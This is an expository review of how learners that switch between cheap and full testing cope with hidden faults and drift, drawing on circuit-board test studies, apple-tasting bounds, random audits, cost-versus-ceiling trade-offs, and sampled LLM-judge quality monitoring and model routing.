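At a pass rate of 86%, close to that of the first test stage in early 2026, the single threshold would still send 6.7% of boards through the reduced plan. Separate thresholds would cut this to 0.5%. They add almost no full testing when 98% of boards pass, but nearly double it when 96% pass. The exit threshold therefore has to be low enough for the normal pass rate to meet it easily, or the learner will stay in the fallback long after conditions have recovered.

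A minimum stay limits how often the learner can switch, but it doesn't require better evidence. Even if full testing had to last at least 150 boards before the single threshold applied, 6.0% of boards would still get the reduced plan when the pass rate is 86%. A minimum stay is more useful when switching is expensive or when the signal comes from a sliding window. In a window of 50 boards, an old failure drops out after 50 more boards, and this alone can lift the measured pass rate above the threshold. With a minimum stay of 50 boards, the decision to leave full testing depends only on results from after the alarm.

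BALLAST must stay in the fallback for a minimum number of successful elections rather than a minimum time. Changing that number from two to one or four made little difference to recovery time. The average stay in the fallback was about 22 seconds, more than a third of a run. Stays may be this long because servers hold elections only when they lose contact with a leader, so a calm network provides few chances to record the successes needed to leave.

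Those successes also come from the longest timeout, so they don't show whether a shorter one would work. Full factory tests are more informative, because they include every step of the reduced plan. Conservative UCB has the least information, because B's results reveal nothing about A. In the example where A falls to 30%, each round of B adds 0.12 to the reserve whether or not A has recovered. Once the reserve check starts to block A, the learner still takes A in about three rounds in ten until A's upper bound falls below 60%. When the safe action reveals nothing about the alternative, a better exit rule would allow a few trials of the alternative and end the fallback only if they went well.

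## What can a learner not see while it takes the cheap action?

When the factory tests a board on its reduced plan, the learner sees only the faults that plan can detect. If only a skipped test can catch a fault, the board passes and the learner records a success.

This distorts both numbers that guide the factory's learner. One is the reward, which Haneefa and colleagues set at 1 when the reduced plan passes a sound board, 0.5 when it catches a defect and −κ when it misses one. A production line that has run only the reduced plan can't tell a missed defect from a sound board, so it would score both as 1, and a plan that missed every defect would get a perfect score. With the faults of early 2026, the reduced plan at the first test stage would have appeared to earn 0.94 per board, whatever the value of κ. With κ at 100, its true average would have been −0.89.

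The other number is the recent pass rate, which also counts an escape as a pass. While the learner keeps choosing the reduced plan, a new fault outside that plan can't lower either number.

### Apple tasting

*Apple tasting* (Long, Helmbold and Littlestone, 2000) introduced the classical model of this feedback. A learner looks at apples one at a time and decides whether to taste or discard each one. Tasting a rotten apple is a mistake, and so is discarding a good one, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives spam filtering as an example. Users rarely check blocked mail, so the filter gets little feedback on it.

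In the factory, running the full plan corresponds to tasting. The two possible mistakes are fully testing a sound board and letting a defect escape. The main result concerns a learner that predicts from a board's visible features whether it is defective. Suppose that, if it always found out the truth afterwards, this learner would fully test at most M₊ sound boards and let at most M₋ defects escape. It can then be adapted to apple tasting so that its expected number of mistakes over T boards is at most

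M₊ + 2√(T M₋).

The adapted learner follows the original one, but when the original would skip the full tests, the adapted learner runs them with probability p. These random tests add at most pT mistakes. They expose about one in every 1/p defects on average, and each time they do, the original learner corrects its rule. It needs at most M₋ corrections, so at most about M₋/p defects escape. The sum pT + M₋/p is smallest when p = √(M₋/T), which gives the formula. With 10,000 boards, M₊ = 10 and M₋ = 4, the learner tests 2% of boards at random and makes at most 410 mistakes, compared with 14 under full feedback.

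No learner can avoid the √T growth in mistakes in every problem. Raman and colleagues give an example that amounts to having unlimited board types, exactly one of which is faulty. With full feedback, a learner can pass every board until the first fault and then make no more mistakes. With apple tasting, the expected number of mistakes is of order √T, or about 100 in 10,000 boards, ignoring constants. If instead every type but one is faulty, the learner can fully test every board until it meets the sound type, so it makes at most one mistake. The missing feedback therefore leads to more mistakes when faults are rare, as they are in a factory.

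If the learner can narrow the possible rules to a finite list, the number of mistakes stays bounded however long it runs. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* describes a learner that makes no random choices and whose mistakes grow only slightly faster than √T, provided that some rule in its class fits all the data. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) extends the model by letting the learner choose which item to judge next.

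These bounds weight both kinds of mistake equally, although an escape usually costs much more than an unnecessary test. They also compare the learner with a single fixed rule, which can cover a fault that first appears with a new supplier's parts if the supplier is a visible feature. But if boards that look the same as before start to fail, no fixed rule fits both periods.

### From the replay to a live production line

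The circuit-board study didn't have this problem, because every board in its logs had gone through the full plan. When the learner chose the reduced plan, the researchers could look up what the omitted steps had found and apply the penalty for an escape.

The same seems to be true of the pass rate. Haneefa and colleagues count a board as a pass if it passed all "executed" steps. On a live line, a board on the reduced plan at the first stage would go through only 32 steps. But they also say that the pass rate captures faults outside the reduced plan, which is possible for boards on that plan only if the replay used the results of all 172 steps.

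They base this statement on a check of all 13,699 first-stage runs, in which every failed step also produced a failed board. The check shows that a board fails a full test if any step fails, but not that the pass rate would reveal a fault when the relevant step is skipped. A skipped step can't fail, so it can't make the board fail.

At the first stage, this would probably have made little difference in early 2026, because the reduced plan alone would have caught most of the defective boards. The pass rate would have been 87.5% instead of 85.7%, still well below the threshold of 93%. At the second stage, the average pass rate would have been 98.1% instead of 98.0%, but the trigger there reacts to short runs of failures. Its live performance would depend on how many of those failures the reduced plan would also have caught, which the study doesn't report.

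The remaining tests can signal a hidden fault when its cause also produces failures that those tests detect. A bad batch of solder, for example, might break several circuits. If a fault affects only one component, and only a skipped step checks that component, the pass rate does not change.

The same production line can then have different pass rates under the two plans. Suppose 4% of boards have faults that both plans catch, and another 8% develop a fault that only the full plan catches. The pass rate will average 88% under the full plan and 96% under the reduced plan. With a threshold of 93%, the learner will tend to stay with whichever plan it is using, so if the new fault appears while it is using the reduced plan, it will tend not to switch to the full one.

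The researchers could run a fairer test with the existing logs. They could repeat the replay but hide the results of skipped steps from the learner, using them only to count escapes. A trial in shadow mode, where engineers decide which plan to run, wouldn't provide the same evidence if they kept running full tests on every board, because the blind spot appears only when boards skip tests.

### Random audits

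A factory can limit the blind spot by giving the full plan to a random share of the boards that would otherwise get the reduced one. This is a form of forced exploration, and its arithmetic is simple. If the share is a, each board with a hidden fault has a probability a of getting the full plan. The average number of escapes before the first find is therefore

(1 − a) / a,

or 19 for a = 5%. The rarity of the fault doesn't affect this number. A fault that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many boards to find, but it also causes a tenth as many escapes per board.

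The table uses the study's drifted rates of 1.8% at the first stage (110 hidden faults in 6,081 boards) and 0.17% at the second (8 in 4,585).

| Share of boards audited | Average escapes before the first find | Boards until the first find, first stage | Same, second stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 99 | 5,500 | 57,000 |
| 5% | 19 | 1,100 | 11,500 |
| 10% | 9 | 550 | 5,700 |
| 20% | 4 | 280 | 2,900 |

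At the first stage, a factory that audited 5% of boards and returned to full testing after finding its first fault would have had about 19 escapes instead of 110. Until then, the audits would have used up 5% of the time saved. At the second stage, the same audits would have had only a one-in-three chance of finding any of the eight hidden faults during the two months.

The number of escapes varies widely around these averages. With 5% audits, the first find comes after 13 or fewer escapes about half the time, but 5% of the time it comes after at least 59. A regular schedule makes it easier to catch faults that come in an unbroken batch. If the factory audits every 20th board, a long batch causes 9.5 escapes on average before the first find, and never more than 19. But a regular schedule could miss a fault entirely if the fault always affects the same position in a repeating sequence, such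 as one of 20 test fixtures.

False alarms already act as unplanned audits. At the first stage, chance alone pushes the pass rate below the threshold about 14% of the time, and many boards then get full tests. These tests would probably expose a 1.8% hidden fault within several hundred boards, but an engineer would still have to notice it and change the reduced plan. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but remove most of these audits.

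Random selection also makes the results easier to interpret. Parikh and colleagues prove that a plain average of results is biased when the chance of trying an action is correlated with its expected result. Suppose half of all boards come from unstable periods, when 5% have a hidden fault, and half from stable periods, when 1% do, so the true average is 3%. If the learner fully tests 90% of the boards from unstable periods and 10% of those from stable ones, it will find hidden faults in 4.6% of the boards it tests. A random audit would find them in 3% on average. The factory can also correct the biased figure by dividing each result by the probability that the board would get a full test, as long as that probability is never zero.

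Finding a common fault takes far fewer audits than proving that faults are rare. The factory needs 35,000 clean results to show that escapes are below its limit. At an audit rate of 5%, it would have to produce about 700,000 boards to collect them, which would take nearly 20 years at the first stage's pace in early 2026.

### Why detecting a hidden change has a price

Parikh and colleagues also proved that no method can detect this kind of change without departing from the current policy. They consider an operator whose policy is the best one for past conditions, and compare a world that has stayed the same with one that has changed only where the policy never goes. The data from the two worlds are identical until the operator tries something else, so any alarm before then is equally likely in both.

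Let c be the smallest loss that one such trial causes if nothing has changed. A method with a false-alarm probability of at most α and a probability of at most β of missing the change must then have an expected loss, in the unchanged world, of at least

c × (1 − α − β).

At the factory's first stage, a full test takes about 32 seconds longer than the reduced plan. With α at 5% and β at 10%, the minimum added testing time is therefore 27 seconds. (This β is not the sensitivity setting in the circuit-board study.)

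This is far below the amount of testing needed in practice, because the theorem counts only the first trial that could reveal the change. If 1.8% of boards have the hidden fault, a 90% chance of finding at least one takes about 126 audits, or 68 minutes of extra testing. The theorem shows that detection requires some extra testing, but a factory needs to calculate the number of audits to plan its budget.

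Avoiding the loss from trying another action can lead to a much larger loss. In another example from the paper, an untried action starts out 0.1 per round worse than the current one and improves by 0.001 in every round that the operator stays with the current action, so the two are equal after 100 rounds. Compared with the best plan fixed in advance, an operator that never tries the other action loses at least about 203 over 1,000 rounds and about 903 over 2,000 rounds. Updating the model more often doesn't help, because the data never include the action that has improved.

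### Exploration and bankruptcy in a vending simulation

Parikh and colleagues then simulated 999 vending machines over 1,024 days. Each day, the operator chose one of six order quantities for each machine. If demand rose above the stock, the operator couldn't tell directly from the sales data how much more a larger order would have earned.

They compared a policy that never changed with four main ways of adapting. Passive adaptation updated its estimate of demand from ordinary sales. UCB and Thompson sampling could explore on any machine on any day. The fourth method ran one-day tests on selected machines every 28 days, with a fixed limit on the tests' expected loss. The table shows how much each method earned relative to the unchanging policy when unsold stock was expensive. The first two columns are medians over five speeds of change, and the last column comes from one stable setting.

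| Method | Hidden rise in demand, many machines | Hidden rise, few machines | No change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passive adaptation | +51% | +16% | +1% |
| UCB | +35% | −5% | −26% |
| Thompson sampling | +50% | −42% | −95% |
| Limited tests | +72% | +11% | −1% |

When unsold stock was cheap, no method improved earnings by more than about 4%, so extra data had little value.

Passive adaptation did well even though the data contained no larger orders. Its model included how each order quantity would perform at each level of demand, so sales at the current quantity gave indirect evidence about the others. A factory would benefit in a similar way if it knew which hidden faults tend to occur with visible ones. Without that knowledge, passive adaptation would learn nothing about the skipped tests.

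In the stable settings, the limited tests usually reduced earnings relative to passive adaptation by about 2% of what the unchanging policy earned, close to the 1.4–1.8% that the simulator had predicted. When many machines changed, choosing tests at random worked about as well as ranking them by their predicted benefit, which supports using simple random audits. The limited tests' advantage over passive adaptation shrank to 2% in a smaller fleet of 27 machines where the change reversed every 256 days.

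To test whether an operator would survive these losses, Parikh and colleagues gave each method a starting balance equal to 30 days of normal profit and charged it a daily fee. A method went bankrupt after ten consecutive days with a negative balance. When few machines changed, UCB and Thompson sampling went bankrupt most often and passive adaptation least often, because of the size of their losses. With a fee of 90% of normal profit, a method that earns 26% less than normal uses up its balance in about 180 days, and one that earns 95% less does so in about 35 days.

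The comparison probably makes exploration look worse than it is. UCB and Thompson sampling each had a single setting for all conditions, and the researchers chose UCB's setting for the case in which mistakes lost little. They tuned the limited tests on some of the simulated changes later used in the evaluation. The results show how much unrestricted exploration can lose, but a more cautious version of UCB might lose much less.

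### Calling a stronger judge sparingly

Companies that monitor language-model products also choose between cheap and costly checks. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) studies a system in which a cheap model scores every answer and a stronger model, which costs eight times as much per call, scores only a sample. The cheap model can miss a fall in quality, just as a reduced test plan can miss a fault.

Li tested this on streams of 1,200 answers. After the first 300, the answers on one topic became less helpful, and the cheap judge overrated all of them. The monitor kept a separate e-process for each combination of topic and scoring criterion. It either sampled at a fixed rate or used escalation, which starts from a low rate and raises it as evidence of a decline builds up. For example, a starting rate of 10% rises to 55% when the evidence is halfway to the alarm threshold.

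| Use of the strong judge | Cost, relative to strong judging of every answer | Median delay, in answers | Changes missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Escalation from 2% | 0.21 | 750 | 95% |
| Escalation from 10% | 0.28 | 706 | 53% |
| Fixed 10% | 0.24 | 789 | 98% |
| Fixed 20% | 0.33 | about 660 | 50% |
| Fixed 30% | 0.43 | about 585 | 28% |
| Every answer | 1.00 | 327 | 2% |

The delays cover only the runs in which the monitor raised an alarm. A miss means it raised none in the 900 answers after the change. There were no false alarms in the runs without a change. Three detectors that used only the cheap judge missed the change in 92–100% of runs.

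A 10% sample does much worse here than you might expect from the audit arithmetic. One failed board can prove that a fault exists, but scores vary even when quality is stable, so the monitor has to collect many low scores before it can rule out chance. Escalation also needs a reasonable starting rate because it can't increase sampling until it has some evidence, and it missed every change when it started at 1%.

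Escalation worked better than rules that used the cheap judge's scores to decide when to call the strong judge. One of those rules called the strong judge so often that the cost rose to about 0.88, and another hardly reacted because the cheap judge overrated even normal answers. Analysing each topic separately also helped. When the monitor combined all topics, it missed the change in every run at sampling rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. A factory that makes several products could similarly miss a fault if it pooled all its audit results.

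The strong judge can also change, for example when its provider updates the model. To detect this, Li had the judge regularly rescore 200 answers with fixed human ratings. Since the answers stay the same, any change in their scores must come from the judge. With a 30% sample of ordinary answers and one rescored answer for every five new ones, the total cost was about 0.64. This setup detected 41 of 60 declines in product quality on one dataset and 56 of 60 on another. When Li made the judge stricter, the monitor correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset and in all 120 on the second.

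Test equipment can fail too, so a factory could check its audits in the same way by regularly running the full plan on a few reference boards with known faults.

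## How should cost savings be weighed against failure exposure?

Even if a factory knows how many defects its reduced test plan misses, it still has to decide whether the saved time is worth them. Let s be the cost that the cheap action saves per unit, e the chance of an escape on a unit handled that way, and L the cost of one escape. The cheap action pays as long as

e × L < s.

Quality engineers have long used this break-even rule for incoming parts. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains the statistician W. Edwards Deming's version. If it costs k₁ to inspect a part and k₂ to repair a product containing a bad part, the buyer should inspect nothing when the share of bad parts is below k₁/k₂, and everything when it is above. In one example, a television maker paid $0.30 to test each circuit, and a bad circuit cost $30 to repair later. The break-even share was 1 in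 100, but only about 1 circuit in 6,700 was bad. Each television contained 60 circuits, so testing them all wasted almost $18 per television.

Deming's rule is all or nothing because it assumes a stable process, in which no part is a better candidate for inspection than any other. Papadakis, who applied the rule to several manufacturing cases, calls it a critical assumption that no batch comes from a period when the process was out of control. Drift breaks this assumption. If e rises and falls over time, switching between the cheap action and the safe one can work better than always taking either, provided the learner can tell when e is high.

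### The rule applied to circuit boards and software

In early 2026, the reduced plan of Haneefa and colleagues saved about 54 hours at the first test stage and had 110 escapes, which is about 30 minutes saved per escape. At the second stage, it saved about 103 hours and had 8 escapes, or about 13 hours per escape. If an hour of testing cost $60, the plan would break even if each escape cost about $30 at the first stage and $770 at the second.

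The factory learner's escape penalty κ sets how heavily an escape counts against the testing time saved. Each point of reward represents the time saved on one sound board, which is 32 seconds at the first stage and 81 seconds at the second. With κ at 100, an escape would count as 54 minutes of testing at the first stage and 2.2 hours at the second. Haneefa and colleagues recommend basing the rewards on each plant's own costs for testing, rework, scrap and escapes.

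The same calculation works with more than two actions. Soni, Parikh and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Workflow Optimization in CI/CD Pipelines*, trained a learner to choose how thoroughly to test each change to a program. Their January 2026 study took place entirely in simulation. Each change had a 15% chance of containing a defect, and the learner had three options:

| Tests | Time | Defects caught | Chance of an escape |
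| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 10 min | 100% | 0% |
| Partial | 3 min | 70% | 4.5% |
| None | 0 min | 0% | 15% |

For a change of average risk, running partial tests is better than running full tests if an escape wastes less than 7/0.045 = 156 minutes. Running no tests is better than running partial tests if an escape wastes less than 3/0.105 = 29 minutes.

The learner cut test time by about 25% and missed up to 5% of defects, while the number of changes processed per hour rose by about 30%. Per 100 changes, it saved 250 minutes and missed at most 0.75 defects, so the policy saves time overall if each missed defect leads to less than about 5.6 hours of lost time. This limit is higher than 156 minutes because the learner kept full tests for risky changes and mostly ran partial tests on the others.

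The simulation counted each escaped defect as only 15 minutes of reverting and debugging. On that assumption, skipping every test would have taken the least time, an average of 2.25 minutes per change. The learner's training reward combined test time with a separate penalty of 1 to 10 per escape. Even with a penalty of 10 and a change certain to contain a defect, the expected total would be 3 + 0.3 × 10 = 6 for partial tests and 10 for full tests. The learner's reported preference for full tests on risky changes therefore doesn't follow from the reward as printed. The time savings and missed defects come from one simulated policy and are weak evidence that such a learner finds the right balance.

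### What does each avoided escape cost?

The break-even rule compares the reduced plan with full testing, but the factory learner also had settings in between. For these, the useful measure is the extra test time per escape avoided. The table gives this ratio, calculated from the circuit-board replay.

| Stage and change of policy | Extra test time | Escapes avoided | Time per escape avoided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
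| First, always reduced to β = 10 | 45.7 h | 102 | 27 min |
| First, β = 10 to β = 50 | 7.5 h | 8 | 56 min |
| Second, always reduced to β = 10 | 1.8 h | 7 | 16 min |
| Second, β = 10 to β = 100 | 3.1 h | 1 | 3.1 h |

At the first stage, a factory that considered an escape as bad as using 40 extra minutes should have chosen β = 10, and one that considered it as bad as using two extra hours should have chosen β = 50. At the second stage, β = 50 was a poor choice however bad the factory considered an escape, because it used 40 minutes more than β = 10 and also had one escape.

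These figures are specific to two months of data and one random run per setting, and the 3.1 hours in the last row depends on a single board. The testing time per avoided escape also tends to rise as escapes become rarer. Going from β = 100 to full testing at the second stage would have taken another 98 hours and avoided no observed escapes.

### Exposure after a change

Before a change, a good reduced plan may let almost nothing through. Most of the exposure then builds up between the change and the learner's return to the safe action:

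expected escapes = D × c × e,

where D is the detection delay in units, c is the share of units that get the cheap action during the delay, and e is the escape rate among those units.

At the factory's first stage, e was 1.8% in early 2026. If 95% of boards get the reduced plan, a delay of 50 boards leads to 0.86 expected escapes, and a delay of 500 boards leads to 8.6. At the second stage, where e was 0.17%, the same delays lead to 0.08 and 0.83 expected escapes.

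The factory also saves test time during the delay, so the net loss is

D × c × (e × L − s).

If each escape loses the factory two hours, it loses an average of 130 − 32 = 98 seconds on every first-stage board tested under the reduced plan. A detection delay of 500 boards then loses about 13.6 hours. An unnecessary full test adds only 32 seconds, so the factory could accept about three of them to shorten the delay by one board. It can use this ratio to set the alarm threshold.

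At the second stage, the same weighting gives 13 − 81 = −68 seconds, so the reduced plan is still worthwhile after the change. Full tests are worthwhile there only if the signal can identify periods when hidden faults are much more common than average.

The formula also shows how quickly the learner must detect a change to stay within the factory's limit of 8.5 escapes per 100,000 boards. If a first-stage change like this one occurs once in 10,000 boards, and there are no escapes at other times, the learner has to return to full testing within about 49 boards. With the second stage's lower escape rate, it would have about 510 boards.

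### When is a reaction worth its cost?

Reacting can be expensive too, especially if it means retraining a model. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (November 2026), Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues studied this with prediction models rather than bandits. Their policy, RAR, retrains only if a detector has raised an alarm, enough true labels have arrived, and accuracy has fallen far enough. If there are signs of trouble but not all three conditions hold, it alerts an engineer. A new model first handles 20% of cases and then all of them, while the old one stays available. If the new model does worse, RAR rolls back.

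They score a policy by

correct predictions − ρ × (retrains + 0.05 × alerts + 0.2 × rollbacks),

where ρ is the cost of one retrain, measured in prediction errors. For a policy that ignores costs when it acts, this score is a straight line in ρ, and two policies break even where their lines cross. On a stream of forest-cover data, RAR made about 29,000 fewer correct predictions than a policy that retrained at every alarm. But its actions cost as much as 200 fewer retrains, so it did better once a retrain cost more than about 29,000/200 = 145 errors.

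If retraining is expensive enough, never reacting becomes the best choice. RAR therefore needs a range of costs in which it beats retraining at every alarm, retraining on a schedule and never retraining. On four of 13 streams, it had one:

| Stream | Cost of one retrain at which RAR led, in errors |
| --- | --- |
| Electricity, with a spell of corrupted data and then a sudden change | 41–1,013 |
| Forest cover | 146–1,706 |
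| Forest cover, with added gradual drift | 162–1,984 |
| Electricity, with an added sudden change | 237–961 |

Four other streams had no such range, and on the remaining five, the start or end of the range varied between random runs. When a retrain counted as only one error, RAR had the highest average score on just one stream, a control without drift, where it tied. Removing the trial period for new models, and with it all rollbacks, raised RAR's score on 11 of 13 streams. The streams are replays of recorded data, some with artificial changes, so these results don't measure what a company would pay to retrain.

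One of the competing policies applied the break-even rule directly. It retrained if

accuracy lost × expected predictions until the next alarm ≥ ρ.

If accuracy has dropped by five percentage points and 4,000 predictions remain, for example, retraining would save 200 errors and be worthwhile at any ρ up to 200. When ρ was at most 10, this policy beat RAR on 10 of 13 streams. But at ρ = 1,000 it almost stopped retraining on the forest-cover stream, its accuracy fell to 42.5%, and RAR finished about 57,000 points ahead. The break-even rule can fail badly if its inputs are wrong, and part of the problem here was that the policy estimated how long a new model would be useful from the average gap between past alarms.

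Methods with similar average scores can also differ in risk. On the original electricity stream, RAR's mean score was 85 points above that of retraining at every alarm, a difference within the noise, but its worst run out of 30 was 1,640 points below. The study also gives every error the same cost, and Sadeghian and colleagues warn that unequal costs could change the rankings.

### Should failures have a price or a ceiling?

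A factory can assign each escape a penalty in hours and minimise the total hours, or it can set a ceiling on the escape rate and save as many hours as possible while staying below it. These goals can lead to different decisions. With a penalty of two hours per escape, the factory should choose β = 10 at the second stage, because avoiding the last escape takes 3.1 hours. But the one remaining escape puts the observed rate at more than twice the factory's ceiling.

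*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues for limits rather than penalties when a requirement on a machine-learning model is not negotiable. A penalty sets a trade-off, and the resulting failure rate depends on everything else in the problem. In one of the paper's examples, a neural network had to have at least half of its connections removed. Finding a penalty that gave roughly this result took seven training runs, while a method that aimed for the limit directly needed one.

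Sometimes no penalty weight produces the desired result. Their simplest example minimises cos x for x between 0 and π/2, while sin x must stay at or below a limit such as 0.5. The right answer is the point where sin x = 0.5. If a penalty c × sin x replaces the limit, the minimum is at π/2 for every c below 1, which breaks the limit, and at 0 for every c above 1, which is needlessly strict. At c = 1 the two endpoints tie, and the right answer is still not a minimum.

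They also object that using a penalty makes it easy to relax a requirement without anyone noticing. Lowering a penalty can look like routine tuning, while raising a permitted failure rate from 1% to 2% openly changes the goal. They consider penalties reasonable for soft preferences.

Rare, serious failures make it especially hard to value an escape in test time. Suppose most escapes do harm equivalent to losing 10 minutes of test time, but one in 1,000 leads to a recall equivalent to losing 10,000 hours. The average harm per escape is then about 10 hours, far above the first stage's 30-minute limit. But there is a 90% chance that none of 110 escapes leads to a recall. In that case, the factory would record an average of 10 minutes, and the reduced plan would seem worthwhile. Even with the correct average, one recall counts the same as 60,000 minor escapes, which is wrong if the recall would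 bankrupt the company.

With a ceiling on the escape rate, the factory doesn't have to estimate the cost of a recall, but compliance is hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that a policy meets the ceiling, the factory needs 35,000 boards without an escape. A policy with half the permitted escape rate would pass this test only 22% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, its rate would have to be about one twenty-eighth of the ceiling. If the factory allowed one escape in the test, it would need about 56,000 boards.

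At the first stage's pace in early 2026, the factory would need almost a year to process 35,000 boards, even if it fully tested every one. If a new defect appears during that year, the earlier boards provide little evidence about the current escape rate. Ramirez and colleagues similarly acknowledge that a model that satisfies a constraint on its training data may violate it on new data.

### ParetoBandit and a price that adjusts itself

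A learner can enforce a ceiling on average cost by raising a penalty on cost when spending exceeds the limit and lowering the penalty when there is room to spare. *ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, April 2026) uses this method to choose a language model for each incoming request. The user sets a ceiling B on the average cost per request, and the learner tries to get the best answers within it.

The learner is a version of UCB that uses information about the request. It discounts old data by a factor of 0.997 per request, for an effective memory of about 333 requests. It picks the model with the highest value of

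predicted quality + uncertainty bonus − (λ₀ + λ) × cost,

where the cost is on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1, λ₀ is a fixed price, and λ is the adjustable one. After each request, the learner updates a recent average of its spending and then the price:

average = 0.95 × old average + 0.05 × latest cost

λ = old λ + 0.05 × (average/B − 1), kept between 0 and 5.

If recent spending is twice the ceiling, λ rises by 0.05 per request. A second rule excludes any model priced above the highest price on offer divided by 1 + λ, so the most expensive model becomes unavailable as soon as λ is above zero.

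Taberner-Miller tested this offline, using three models' stored answers to 1,824 prompts. Another language model had scored each answer from 0 to 1. The cheapest model, Llama-3.1-8B, cost about $0.00003 per request, and the most expensive, Gemini-2.5-Pro, cost about $0.015. In one experiment, Gemini's price dropped to almost nothing after 608 prompts and returned to normal after another 608. The table shows average spending as a multiple of the ceiling.

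| Ceiling and policy | Normal price | Price cut | Price restored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0.0003, forgetting only | 2.62 | 0.88 | 5.50 |
| $0.0003, ParetoBandit | 1.01 | 0.95 | 1.04 |
| $0.0019, forgetting only | 3.08 | 0.17 | 4.93 |
| $0.0019, ParetoBandit | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.95 |

Forgetting alone can increase spending because the learner retries neglected models, including the expensive one. With the adjustable price, spending never exceeded the ceiling by more than about 4%. During the price cut, ParetoBandit used Gemini more, which raised average quality by 0.071 under the tighter ceiling and 0.018 under the looser one.

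Existing proofs don't guarantee these results, because the smoothing, the exclusion rule and the changing data all violate their assumptions. The ceiling also applies to average spending, so a single request to Gemini can cost 50 times the tighter limit.

In a second experiment, the score of the mid-priced model, Mistral-Large, fell from about 0.92 to 0.75 while its price stayed the same. With a ceiling of $0.00066, ParetoBandit kept spending within the limit but reduced Mistral's share of requests only from 71% to 50%. Without a ceiling, the learner maintained its earlier quality by using Gemini more, at 24% higher cost. After Mistral recovered, the learner with the ceiling regained 97.5% of its original average quality within 608 prompts, though recovery took longer after deeper falls.

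The factory needs the reverse, which is to minimize cost while keeping failures below a set limit. Taberner-Miller leaves a similar version, with a minimum level of quality, to future work. A limit on failures would be much harder to enforce than a limit on cost, because the learner sees the cost of every request but may see an escape only once in thousands of boards, if at all.

Suppose the factory used the same update with its escape limit as B, and learned of each escape immediately. One escape would lift the recent average to 5%, almost 600 times the limit, and λ would jump to its maximum. λ would return to zero after about 240 boards without another escape. The learner would be cautious briefly after each failure and have no warning before the next. To act earlier, it would need a more frequent signal that predicts escapes, such as the pass rate, or regular audits.
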